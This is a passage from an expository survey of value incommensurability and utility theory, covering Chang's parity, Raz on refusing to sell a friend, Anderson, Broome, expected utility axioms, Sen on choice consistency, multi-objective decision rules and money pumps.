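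Since neither of them was more creative and they were not equally so, some other positive relation must hold between them.

The third premise is the weak point. It resembles the claim that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, which leads by small steps to a heap with no grains. Someone who believes in incomparability thinks that Mozart was more creative than the worse sculptors and incomparable with the best. On that view, comparability must end at some step or over a vague range of steps, so the premise assumes what Chang needs to prove. The premise is still attractive, because it would be strange if an extra month of practice made a sculptor incomparable with Mozart.

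The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz explains parity by defining one thing as better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and two things as on a par if reason permits people to prefer either one. Two sensible people could then choose differently between the law and the clarinet without either making a mistake. Once Rabinowicz also allows for people who have no preference, there are fifteen possible relations, although he grants that some may never occur. In *Incommensurability and vagueness* (2009), he shows how a model of this kind can also include vagueness, which casts doubt on Broome's view that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability.

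### How people use "better"

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* (2022) that the meaning of comparative words rules out all these exotic relations. They think that if two things can be good to some degree in the same sense, one is at least as good as the other. They say the same of every comparative, including "funnier", "tidier" and "more beautiful".

One argument that such goods are comparable rests on inferences that people make without hesitation. For example, if Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, people infer that Kyle's is better. If the papers were incommensurable, the first statement would be true and the second false. Likewise, if Raz's two careers, in law and as a clarinettist, are incommensurable, it should be correct to say that the law is not as good as the clarinet and the clarinet is not as good as the law. Most people hear this as a contradiction.

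People do not reason this way about every relation. If my carburettor is not part of your computer, nobody concludes that your computer is part of my carburettor. Dorr and colleagues also consider whether people simply assume, whenever they use a comparative, that the things being compared can be ranked. Against this, they point out that a teacher can say that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will only get an A minus. The remark sounds fine even when each paper is better in some respects and nobody knows whether the papers can be ranked overall.

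An opponent could answer that people learn to use "better" on easy cases and carry the habit over to hard ones. Dorr and colleagues reply that a generalisation with few exceptions does not usually feel like a logical truth. Most food is not pecan pie, but nobody thinks that being food rules out being pecan pie. Like Broome, they explain the hard cases as borderline cases of a vague word, but they do not use his collapsing principle and give a counterexample to it. If a sculptor is halfway through soldering a bronze crown on to a statue, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The principle implies that the statue is definitely heavier than the old bronze and definitely lighter than the old and new bronze together, as if only some of the crown belonged to it.

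Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to a different set of arguments against incommensurability, which rests on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. This principle implies that two incommensurable careers must either both be good or both fail to be good. A series of careers, each incommensurable with the next, could then never lead from a good career to one that isn't good. Defenders of incommensurability therefore have a motive to reject the principle, but they must also explain why it sounds so obvious.

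The evidence from language is a strong reason to doubt that the English word "better" allows for definite incommensurability, but it gives little help to someone choosing a career. She may be convinced that one option is at least as good as the other without knowing which, or there may be no determinate answer.

### Refusing to sell a friend

The small improvement argument works for any two goods that are different enough. Raz gave another argument that applies only to certain goods, such as friendship. *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (Chang 2001) illustrates it with a billionaire who offers Chang a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve.

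A banknote has almost no value in itself, so comparing a friendship with money means comparing it with what the money would buy. If someone would spend the million on an operation to save her mother's life, she would be comparing Eve's friendship with her mother's life. Chang therefore takes "money" to mean what she calls mere market goods, such as a new car, a luxury cruise or a fine meal.

Raz observed that most people would refuse the offer and resent the suggestion that they might accept. He thought that these reactions are part of what friendship is, because social conventions settle what friends do. Someone who would sell Eve was never her friend. Chang reconstructs the rest of his argument as a process of elimination:

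1. A friend's refusal expresses a high regard for the friendship, so it must rest on some belief about how friendship compares with money.
2. It cannot rest on the belief that the friendship is worth less than the money, or that they are worth the same, because neither shows a high regard for friendship over money.
3. It cannot rest on the belief that the friendship is worth more, because someone who believed this would happily pay money to get a friend, and people refuse to do that too.
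4. So it rests on the belief that neither is better and they are not equally good.
5. Since the refusal is part of being a friend, so is this belief.

Raz's conclusion is about what friends believe. He did not think there was a further truth, independent of anyone's way of life, about whether friendship and money are comparable. In his view, people who say that money matters more to them than friends are incapable of having friends, but they are not mistaken.

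One difficulty is that people often give up friendships for money when they move away for a better-paid job, and their friends seldom accuse them of betrayal. Raz explained that moving for work and accepting cash not to see a friend symbolise different things. Work and friendship are both parts of a life that compete for time and attention, and people may strike their own balance between them. Someone who accepts cash not to see a friend treats that friend's company as something for sale. Raz allowed that some ways of balancing work and friendship are also disloyal, so a person who moved away for every trivial pay rise might show a similar lack of regard.

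Many people who would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to a carcinogen accept higher wages for a job with the same exposure. Similarly, a woman might refuse 100,000 to drop a friend, then lose touch with him after moving for an extra 10,000 a year. An economist inferring the price of the friendship from her behaviour would get two very different answers, because she was choosing between different things each time.

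Raz seems right about the refusal. Eve would have reason to be hurt if her friend asked the billionaire for a week to think about it. It is much less clear that the friend must believe anything about incommensurability.

On Raz's view, anyone who thinks her friendship is worth more than one dollar is incapable of friendship. Chang objects that a friend may surely think this. Chang also imagines someone who had never considered whether friendship and money are comparable before a philosopher asked her, and who then says that they are. It would be absurd to conclude that none of her past friendships was real.

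Her next objection is that incommensurability is symmetrical. If friendship is incommensurable with money, money is incommensurable with friendship, so a belief in incommensurability cannot express more regard for one than for the other. Someone who thinks that careers in law and in playing the clarinet are incommensurable is not praising either. When people do use "incomparable" as praise, for instance of a pianist's performance, they mean that it is far better than the others. If Raz relied on this meaning, his argument would show only that friends think friendship is far better than money.

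Chang also rejects the third step of the elimination argument. People may refuse to pay for friends simply because friends are not for sale. Care for another person has to develop over time, so nobody can buy it. If a lonely yacht owner could trade his yacht to God for a shared past with a friend, he would probably accept, and he should.

Raz himself saw that someone could refuse both to buy and to sell friends because he ranks avoiding such deals first, friendship second and money third. He replied that most people don't value these things that way, since they don't think that a person who gives up friendship for wealth acts against reason. Chang thinks the reasonable choice between friendship and luxuries depends on what else the person has. Someone who has the necessities but neither friends nor luxuries would be making a mistake to pursue luxuries if he were just as likely to succeed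 in making friends. Someone who already has a loving family and many friends might reasonably want a few luxuries instead of one more friend.

### Ways of valuing

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reached a conclusion like Raz's, but hers does not depend on whether a person has joined in the practice of friendship. She thinks that for something to be good is roughly for it to be rational to value it, and that people value things in different ways. They may use a car, admire a painting, respect a stranger and love a friend. She also holds that a judgement comparing the overall worth of two goods can be true only if the comparison has some practical use, so two goods are incommensurable if there is never a good reason to compare them.

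Anderson describes three ways a comparison can lack a use. It may be pointless, like ranking every work of art ever made. People may do better to follow a whim, as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. Or the goods may play such different parts in deliberation that comparing them makes no sense. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks she should ask what she owes each of them, and that she can answer without working out which has more value. Unlike money, which is something to have more or less of, a mother or a friend has a status that calls for a certain kind of treatment.

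Chang answers that nearly any comparison can become useful. Comparing a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti seems silly, but it becomes useful if both are entries in a competition for young artists. Someone free to choose a dessert on a whim may still have good reason to compare the desserts' nutritional content. On mothers and friends, Chang thinks Anderson has confused comparing things with either measuring them in a common unit or trying to produce as much value as possible. Things can be ranked without a common unit, and nobody has to maximise the number of Monets just because a Monet is better than a child's finger painting.

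This shows that we cannot infer that things are incommensurable from the fact that people value them in different ways. It is a weaker objection to Anderson's account of how the daughter should decide. She may well decide directly from what she owes her mother, without relying on any comparison of the two relationships, even a true one.

### A friendship better than any sum

To explain what Raz and Anderson had in mind, Chang suggests that one good can be *emphatically better* than another, meaning that it is better and would remain better however much the other was improved in kind. Chang's friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars' worth of market goods if it is better than that amount and every larger amount. In that case, her refusal expresses a high regard for the friendship, and she has compared the two after all.

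Eve's case differs from parity in the effect of adding money. If careers in law and clarinet playing are on a par, a ten-dollar pay rise wouldn't make either better than the other, but Chang agrees that a large enough rise could. Eve's friendship is already better than the money and would remain better however much was offered.

Some sums of money can be better than some friendships. Chang describes a slightly awkward friendship with a butcher, who exchanges remarks with her about the weather and the children while he serves her. The friendship is worth having, but she thinks a million dollars' worth of market goods is better. Friendship is still a higher kind of good than money, because some friendships are emphatically better than some sums.

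This view fits what people think about the billionaire's offer better than Raz's does, but it fits the distant job less well. If a close friendship is better than any amount of market goods, it is puzzling that a sensible person would risk one for a higher salary. Chang thinks a more detailed description of the options removes the puzzle, since a salary is not payment for dropping a friend, and a job may also bring interesting work or security for a family. But then emphatic betterness applies only when nothing except luxuries is at stake, which is rare outside philosophers' examples. For example, a poor person who took the million might spend it on her children's health.

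### Choosing without a best option

If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, nobody can justify choosing either of two incommensurable careers. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker requirement, that the option be no worse than any alternative, and by that standard choosing either career is justified. Raz similarly thought that a person has good reasons for each career and may follow her will. Chang sets a stricter requirement, that some positive relation hold between the options, so people can choose rationally between careers that are on a par but not between careers that are incomparable. Other philosophers think it is sometimes enough for an option to be good, whatever the alternatives are like.

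What the chooser should do depends on why she cannot rank the careers. If there is a true ranking that she does not know, she should look for more evidence about the careers and then act on her best estimate. If the careers are roughly equal or on a par, she can take either. Chang adds that she can then commit herself to the one she takes, and that this gives her a new reason to stay with it. If she commits herself to the clarinet on Monday, she has a new reason on Tuesday to turn down law.

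Broome thinks vagueness explains what goes wrong when people do not stick to their choices better than incommensurability does. Suppose Sartre's student could leave for Britain by a fairly safe route on Monday but decides to stay with his mother. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is left, and he takes it. The result is definitely worse than if he had taken the safe route. If staying was definitely incommensurable with both routes, each choice was permissible and he may have done nothing wrong. If the difficulty was vagueness, then however anyone makes "better" precise, either the safe route was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous route. So Broome can conclude that the student definitely chose wrongly on one of the two days, although there may be no answer as to which.

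The views also differ about risky choices. In a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Caspar Hare to Raz's careers, a person chooses between two gambles, and a fair coin decides which career she gets.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble with a bonus | Lawyer, plus ten dollars | Clarinettist, plus ten dollars |
| Gamble without a bonus | Clarinettist | Lawyer |

Hare thinks that she should take the gamble with the ten-dollar bonus, since both gambles give her an even chance of each career and only one adds the money. But if the careers are on a par, she knows that however the coin lands, the result will be no better than what the other gamble would have given her. Philosophers still disagree about which consideration should decide her choice. On the vagueness view, she should clearly take the bonus, because the ten dollars raises the average value of the outcomes on every way of making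 "better" precise.

Most people find the billionaire's offer easier to decide on than any of these cases, but the theories justify refusing it differently. Chang holds that someone who has the necessities of life and refuses to give up a close friend has picked the better option. Anderson holds that she has given Eve her due and doesn't need to know which option is better. Raz thought she refuses because she is a friend, and that a man who accepts makes no mistake as long as he realises he is not capable of friendship.

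## What a utility function represents

Economists would say that a woman who refuses a million to give up her friend and a man who accepts the same offer are both maximising utility. How informative this description is depends on what "utility" means. The word first referred to something fairly definite, the benefit that money brings its owner.

### Utility as a correction to money

Early writers on probability valued a gamble at its mean, the sum of each prize multiplied by its probability. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), objected that nobody can value a risk properly without considering what the gain would be worth to the person who gets it. A poor man usually gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain, though Bernoulli allowed for exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to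 buy his freedom.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Utility is then the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a fortune adds the same utility whether it starts at 10 or at 10,000.

Suppose a woman can exchange her whole wealth of 100 for an even chance of 200 or 40. The mean is 120, so the old rule tells her to accept. With logarithmic utility, she values the gamble at

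½ log 200 + ½ log 40 = log √(200 × 40) ≈ log 89.4.

She values the gamble the same as having about 89 for certain, a sum that economists call its *certain equivalent*, so she keeps her 100. She would be risking dividing her money by 2.5 for an equal chance of doubling it.

The same formula explains why nobody pays a fortune to play a coin game with an infinite mean payout. The player gets 1 ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to the mean. For a player with logarithmic utility and no other money, the game is worth 2 ducats.

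An agent that wants only money can maximise utility without maximising its expected wealth. The woman who keeps her 100 may be such an agent. She ranks guaranteed sums purely by size, but she does not maximise her expected wealth. With a logarithmic utility function, the trading program described earlier would never stake its whole balance on the bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If it could choose its stake, it would bet a fifth of its balance each time.

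### From a ranking to numbers

Bernoulli treated utility as an amount of benefit, but Pareto's successors used utility numbers only to record how an agent ranks options. In their theory, a function *u* represents an agent's preferences if *u*(*x*) is at least as large as *u*(*y*) exactly when the agent likes *x* at least as much as *y*.

For a finite set of options, complete and transitive preferences guarantee that a utility function exists. Each option's score can be the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If Ruth likes teaching best, is indifferent between accounting and library work, and likes selling insurance least, the scores are 4, 3, 3 and 1. Options in an endless list can be scored one at a time, starting with 0 for the first. Each later option gets the same score as any earlier option it ties with. Otherwise, it scores above the highest so far if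 it is better than all the earlier options, below the lowest if it is worse than all of them, or halfway between its nearest neighbours. A halfway score is always available because another fraction lies between any two fractions.

Both conditions are also necessary. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, and "larger than" is transitive, so numbers cannot represent preferences with gaps or circles in them. (Whether a rational agent must have complete preferences is a further question.)

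Quantities that vary continuously, such as litres of wine, require a further condition, usually *continuity*. Preferences are continuous if, whenever an agent prefers one basket of goods to another, she also prefers any basket close enough to the first to any basket close enough to the second. Ross, in *The Economic Agent*, credits the economist Gérard Debreu with the theorem that continuous preferences have a continuous utility function.

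The resulting numbers are purely ordinal, so Ruth's 4, 3, 3 and 1 could just as well be 1,000, 2, 2 and −7. The gap between teaching and accounting is small in the first set and large in the second, but neither gap measures how much better teaching is for her. Ruth's 4 also cannot be compared with her brother's 3.

Teaching's higher utility also cannot explain Ruth's preference for it, since teaching gets the higher number because she prefers it. Economists disagree about whether the preference explains anything. Revealed-preference theorists try to account for choice without referring to mental states. Anderson (2016), in *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice*, instead treats a preference as a mental state that at least reliably accompanies choosing one thing and giving up another, and derives value from preference rather than the reverse. On this account, Ruth's preference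 can help explain her choice, but the number only represents the preference.

### Numbers for gambles

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get more informative numbers from preferences among gambles. In their usual modern form, the axioms are:

1. Completeness: the agent's preferences among gambles are complete.
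2. Transitivity: they are also transitive.
3. Continuity: if she prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, there is some probability *p*, between 0 and 1, at which she is indifferent between *B* for certain and a gamble that gives *A* with probability *p* and *C* otherwise.
4. Independence: if she prefers *A* to *B*, she also prefers a chance *p* of *A* to the same chance of *B*, when both gambles give the same *C* otherwise.

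An agent who satisfies all four prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility, for some assignment of utilities to outcomes.

The axioms also give a way to find the utilities. We can assign teaching a utility of 1 and unemployment a utility of 0. If Ruth is indifferent between a guaranteed accounting job and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of teaching and a 20 per cent chance of unemployment, accounting has a utility of 0.8. An even chance of accounting or unemployment must then have a utility of 0.4. By independence, she can replace accounting with the equally good gamble, which leaves her a 40 per cent chance of teaching and a 60 per cent chance of unemployment.

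The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Any other function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive. In all of these functions, the difference in utility between unemployment and accounting is four times the difference between accounting and teaching.

Ruth's utility of 0.8 for accounting partly reflects how she feels about risk, so the theorem doesn't show that accounting would do her 80 per cent as much good as teaching. Someone who thought teaching twice as good as accounting might still demand a very high chance of it before she risked unemployment. Even if her brother's scale also runs from 0 to 1, he would not necessarily gain as much from his best job as she would from hers.

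Von Neumann and Morgenstern thus arrived at Bernoulli's method of averaging utilities without assuming that utility is an amount of benefit. Lengwiler (*The Origins of Expected Utility Theory*, 2008) thinks that the earliest statements of the theory were the most powerful and that economists took surprisingly long to see its potential.

### When one good always comes first

Anderson observes that comparability, together with some other assumptions, amounts to the claim that everything has its price. This does not mean that money can buy everything. A tennis player cannot buy a fair victory, but she can value one in dollars, and a player who is paid to fix a match has sold her chance of one.

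People who give one good strict priority over another do not put prices on things in this way. An example is the reader who compares lives by their hours of poetry and counts doughnuts only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive. Yet if poetry can come in any amount, however finely divided, no utility function represents them:

1. Suppose that some function *u* does. For any amount of poetry *x*, she prefers *x* with one doughnut to *x* with none, so *u*(*x*, 1) is larger than *u*(*x*, 0).
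2. Each amount of poetry therefore has its own interval of numbers, from *u*(*x*, 0) up to *u*(*x*, 1).
3. If *y* is more poetry than *x*, even by a second, she prefers *y* without a doughnut to *x* with one. The interval for *y* therefore lies wholly above the interval for *x*, and no two intervals overlap.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, that is, a fraction of whole numbers. Since the intervals do not overlap, each amount of poetry has a different fraction.
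5. A mathematician can list all the fractions one after another. As Georg Cantor proved, no such list can include every real number, so there are more amounts of poetry than fractions. This is a contradiction, and *u* does not exist.

The proof needs only one doughnut, but the amount of poetry must vary continuously. If poetry comes only in whole hours, the formula *h* + *d*/(1 + *d*) represents the reader's preferences over *h* hours and *d* doughnuts. Two hours and a million doughnuts score just under 3, while three hours and no doughnuts score exactly 3. A utility function can therefore represent a reader who counts in whole hours, or even in whole seconds. The theorem shows that an agent can rank every pair of options without maximising any single number. She could still use two numbers, one for each good. Ross's definition of an economic agent excludes her because it requires a utility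 function.

Strict priority also conflicts with the continuity axiom for gambles. If the reader extends her rule to chances, she will give up a doughnut for any chance of more poetry, however small, so no probability makes her indifferent. Someone who gave her own safety strict priority over doughnuts would never risk crossing a road to buy one.

Someone can refuse to sell a friend without giving friendship strict priority of this kind. Suppose Eve's friend assigns the friendship a utility of 1,000, and no amount of luxury adds more than 1. She will refuse every offer of luxuries in exchange for Eve. But if a cruise adds ½, she will take it as long as the chance that it ends the friendship is below 1 in 2,000. This may partly explain why people who would never sell a friend move away for work and hope to stay in touch.

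### Fred and the concert

A critic may suspect that utility functions describe people too easily if they can describe the miser, the woman who keeps her friend and nearly everyone else. Economists seem to face the same dilemma with "utility" as with "wealth", because the claim that everyone always maximises it is false if the word means some particular good and empty if it means whatever they choose.

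The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester accepts something close to the second claim and denies that it is empty. In his book *Escape from Leviathan*, he holds that people always attempt whatever they most want at that moment, among the options they think they have, and that these wants need not be selfish. He regards this as true a priori, that is, independently of observation.

Frederick (2013), in *Adversus Homo Economicus*, tests Lester's theory that people always act on their strongest interest. In his example, Fred has a ticket for a concert but misses it to cheer up a friend. Fred's urge to help may have been stronger than his longing for the music. He may instead have had no urge to help, but thought his visit would do her more good than the concert would do him. Or he may have gone out of obligation, with no idea which was more valuable. Lester's theory gives the same explanation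 in all three cases, that Fred acted on his strongest interest. Frederick thinks this adds nothing to anyone's understanding of Fred, and that the theory is trivial if it simply defines whatever people do as what they prefer.

Lester, in *Adversus "Adversus Homo Economicus"*, answers that he has not stipulated anything. He finds it unintelligible that someone could choose what they do not, in any sense, most want to do. He adds that an a priori truth can be useful, as the mathematics of game theory is. He compares his theory to the discovery that DNA underlies all life on Earth, which is not considered vacuous just because it covers every species. The comparison does not help him much, because a biologist could find an organism without DNA, whereas Lester has ruled out in advance any action without a strongest want.

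Frederick and Lester also disagree about habit. Frederick drinks a glass of orange juice every morning while the kettle boils, and sometimes knows he drank it only because he sees the used glass. He thinks he neither desired the juice nor valued it. Lester replies that if Frederick had thought about it at the time, he would have realised that he preferred following the habit to any alternative that came to mind.

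Frederick's most technical objection comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who argued that decision-makers *satisfice*, or look for an option that is good enough. The usual reply is that they stop searching when searching further is no longer worthwhile. Frederick considers this circular, because nobody can know what more information is worth without knowing what it will reveal. Lester answers that decision-makers do not need to calculate this, because at some point acting now appeals to them more than searching further.

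These replies are consistent, but they leave Lester with a modest claim. He denies that his theory has people maximising satisfaction over time. A man who buys a book on Monday, sells it at a loss on Tuesday and buys it back on Wednesday may have done what he most wanted each day. Lester's theory fits him, but an economist who assumed fixed preferences would have to explain what had changed. So even if Lester is right about each action, one utility function may not cover several of them. His aim is instead to connect all action with the theories of liberty and welfare in his book. Frederick grants that economists can use economic man as a simplifying assumption to help them make predictions.

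### Two shopping trips

Economists can be wrong to assume that the same utility function explains several choices. Suppose a shopper buys 4 books and 1 bottle of wine on one trip, and 1 book and 4 bottles on another, after prices have changed.

| | Cost of 4 books and 1 bottle | Cost of 1 book and 4 bottles |
|---|---|---|
| First trip: book 2, bottle 1 | 9 (her choice) | 6 |
| Second trip: book 1, bottle 2 | 6 | 9 (her choice) |

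Each time, she paid 9 for one basket when she could have had the other for 6. No utility function that rises with both goods can account for these choices. On the first trip she bought (4, 1), but 2 books and 5 bottles would also have cost 9. So (4, 1) must be at least as good as (2, 5), which is better than (1, 4) because it contains more of both goods. On the second trip she bought (1, 4) when (5, 2) would also have cost 9, so (1, 4) must be at least as good as (5, 2), which is better than (4, 1) for the same reason. It follows that (4, 1) would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

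The contradiction holds only if her tastes stayed the same, she had only these goods to choose from, and she always wants more of both. Without the last condition, an economist could say she is indifferent between all baskets, which is consistent with anything she might buy.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases contains no circle of this kind, of any length, some utility function that rises with every good fits the whole record. So the theory rules out exactly the records that contain a circle. If a woman's income doubles while prices stay the same, and she spends all of it both before and after, her purchases cannot form a circle, because she could not have afforded the later basket earlier. The theory is a demanding test only when price changes make different baskets affordable.

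A shopper whose choices are consistent may be a miser, a glutton, or a nun buying for an orphanage. Utility theory therefore constrains how one person's choices fit together but implies very little about what she wants. Neither half of the dilemma applies to the theory in this form.

### The guest who avoids the largest slice

An economist can remove the contradiction in the shopper's choices by describing her purchases differently. Perhaps she was choosing a wedding present on the first trip and buying for her own party on the second. This could well be true, and wine for a wedding present is a different good from wine for her own party. But the two trips were also on different dates. If wine on the 3rd and wine on the 10th always count as different goods, no record of purchases could ever contradict the theory.

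The economist Amartya Sen showed that it is hard to avoid choosing how to describe the options. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a man who picks apple pie over brownies, but picks the brownies when he hears that there is also chocolate mousse. Most people would find this puzzling. Sen's polite guest does much the same. He won't take the largest slice of cake, so when he is offered a small slice and a medium one, he takes the small one. When his host adds a large slice, he takes the medium one. Adding a slice he doesn't take has reversed his choice between small and medium, yet he seems perfectly sensible.

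Sen concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that Sen's descriptions leave out features that matter to the chooser. The guest cares about size, but also about not taking the largest slice. Suppose the three slices have sizes 1, 2 and 3, and he scores each slice by its size, except that the largest on the plate scores 0. When only the small and medium slices are offered, they score 1 and 0. When the large one is added, the scores are 1, 2 and 0, so he switches from the small slice to the medium one while maximising the same function. The theory can still be proved wrong, because it predicts that he will take the second-largest slice from a plate of five different sizes,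 and he might take the smallest instead.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish such cases from ones where the list of options gives the chooser information. In an example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders fish rather than steak, but switches to steak when the waiter mentions that there are also snails and frog's legs. The customer thinks only good restaurants serve those, and wants steak only from a good restaurant. In an example of Sen's, a woman agrees to have coffee with a man she has just met, but goes home when he suggests marijuana as an alternative. In these cases the theorist can redescribe the options as uncertain prospects, such as a steak with some chance of being good.

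Another approach treats a choice that manners forbid as if it were unavailable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think this is too rigid, because people sometimes break the rules. A guest who has not eaten a mango for five years may take the last one, even though he would have left the last pear.

Their own method is more flexible. For each option, the theorist specifies which differences between menus matter to the chooser, and treats the option as a new one when menus differ in those ways. If no differences matter, the result is the original theory, which the polite guest violates. If every difference matters, "a small slice from a plate of two" and "a small slice from a plate of three" are separate options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so inconsistency is logically impossible.

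Choices alone do not determine where to stop between these extremes. Broome suggested in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. By that rule, a guest may distinguish taking the largest slice from taking a medium-sized one, but the shopper may not distinguish two bottles merely by the date. The rule keeps the theory from becoming empty, but anyone who applies it needs a view about which preferences are reasonable. Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept part of Sen's argument, namely that however the outcomes are redescribed, an observer has to know that the guest is being polite before she can tell that his choices make sense.

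### Commitment and rankings of rankings

Sen had raised a related difficulty in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If hearing about torture makes someone miserable and he tries to stop it, he acts from *sympathy*, because his own welfare depends on what happens to others. If it makes him no worse off but he thinks it is wrong and tries to stop it, he acts from *commitment*. Commitment can lead people to choose something they expect to leave them worse off than an available alternative.

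Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is furious when he takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself. The second sees no reason for him to complain, since the small apple is what he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because the other's enjoyment pleased him, he would indeed have nothing to complain about. His anger suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of good manners, which he expected the other boy to follow too.

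Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that sympathy is easier to reconcile with the orthodox theory of rational choice than commitment is. An economist can count another person's happiness among the things that make someone better off. Commitment is harder to accommodate if utility is meant to measure welfare, because it can lead people to choose something that leaves them worse off. Suppose a boy takes the smaller of two apples out of commitment, although the larger one would leave him better off. An economist can still define utility by choice and give the small apple the higher number, but this number no longer shows which apple is better for his welfare.

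*Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), a blog post, quotes Sen's complaint that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise what he thinks he should do, and describe what he does. Sen wrote that someone who has no use for the distinctions between these four things may be consistent, but "must be a bit of a fool".

Sen therefore proposed a richer structure that includes *metarankings*, or rankings of rankings. Fred might rank the concert above the visit by how much he would enjoy each, and the visit above the concert by what he owes his friend. He can then rank these two rankings, judging it better to act on the second. If he goes to the concert anyway, he has acted on the ranking he thinks worse. Lester also distinguishes wants from wants about wants, but he holds that the stronger of the two always prevails, so in his theory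 Fred at the concert has done what he then thought best. Sen's structure, like Hirschman's preferences about preferences, can describe Fred as going to the concert while still thinking the visit would be better.

Fred's actual choices can still have a utility function if he has a metaranking, but the metaranking adds information about him that the function leaves out. Ross would probably say that economists can do without this information, because he thinks an economic agent is a theoretical construction that they need not equate with a whole person. This is a good defence of using utility functions to predict demand, where it makes no difference whether somebody buys a train ticket to enjoy a concert or to visit a friend out of obligation.

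It does not cover using the same numbers to measure how well off people are. Suppose Ruth would give up teaching only for 50,000 a year more than it pays, partly because she feels committed to the children. If the school closed and a court awarded her 50,000 a year on top of her old salary, she might be better off, by her own estimate, than she was as a teacher, even though she would have refused to make the exchange.

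## Whether an agent with several objectives can choose coherently

A utility function records Ruth's final ranking, but not how she reached it from conflicting aims such as good pay, useful work and free evenings. Engineers who build machines with several aims have to decide in advance how to combine them, so they have written rules for doing this. Some of these rules always produce a complete ranking, while others leave some pairs of options unranked. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent with such gaps in its preferences can avoid choosing against its own interests.

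### Four rules for two objectives

Suppose a graduate has three job offers and scores each out of 10, first for pay and then for interest. A bank scores (10, 0), an archaeological dig scores (0, 10) and a small museum scores (4, 4). She could use any of these rules:

- Weighted sum: multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and take the job with the largest total.
- Strict priority: take the best-paid job, and use interest only to break ties.
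- Thresholds: reject any job that scores below 3 on either objective, and take the best-paid job that remains.
- Undominated choice: reject any job if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on one, then pick any job that remains. Economists call the remaining options *Pareto optimal*.

With strict priority she joins the bank, and with thresholds she joins the museum. Undominated choice allows any of the three jobs. With a weighted sum she may choose the bank or the dig, but never the museum. If pay has a weight of *w* and interest a weight of 1 − *w*, the bank scores 10*w*, the dig 10(1 − *w*) and the museum 4. One of the weights must be at least a half, so either the bank or the dig scores at least 5.

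This matters less if she can mix the jobs. If she alternated between the bank and the dig, she would average 5 on each objective, which beats the museum on both. But if she has to take one job for life, tossing a coin between the bank and the dig would leave her either bored or poor.

A utility function can still favour the museum if it combines the scores differently. If she judges each job by its lower score, the museum gets 4 and the others get 0. If she adds the square roots of the scores, the museum gets 4 and the others get about 3.2. This second formula suits someone who cares less about each extra point than about the one before. Changing the weights cannot correct scores that misstate how much each extra point is worth, because weights only express how much one objective matters compared with another.

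If she uses a formula such as taking the lower score, she must also decide whether to average before or after applying it. A coin toss between the bank and the dig has average scores of (5, 5), so it gets 5 if she averages first. If she applies the formula to each outcome and then averages, it gets 0. Averaging first makes sense if she will face the same choice every year, and averaging last makes sense if she will face it once.

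Engineers use both weights and undominated choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes self-driving cars that choose a path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing them in driving scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible view of how to share out risk. Wang contrasts this with a study of how far donated livers should travel. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a fairer chance, but the organs deteriorate on the way. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies, identified the dominated ones, and left the choice among the others to policymakers.

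Undominated choice often eliminates very little. In Wang's example, someone can either prevent the Holocaust or have a piece of cake, and neither option dominates because each is better in one respect. Strict priority eliminates too much, since the graduate would give up any amount of interest for a tiny rise in pay. Thresholds can let a tiny shortfall outweigh a large advantage. With a minimum of 3, she would turn down a job at (10, 2.9) for one at (3, 3), and if every job fell short she would need another rule.

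Many people ignore small differences in pay and notice only large ones. This can cause a worse problem, because their preferences can form a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who can be a full professor on 5,000 dollars, an associate professor on 5,500 or an assistant professor on 6,000. She thinks a higher rank is worth giving up 500 dollars but not 1,000. So she prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full.

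### Money pumps

The academic's dean can exploit this circle. She starts with the full professorship, and he charges her 20 dollars to swap it for the assistant post, 20 to swap that for the associate post, and 20 to get the full professorship back. She ends up in her original post, 60 dollars poorer. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*, and Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility.

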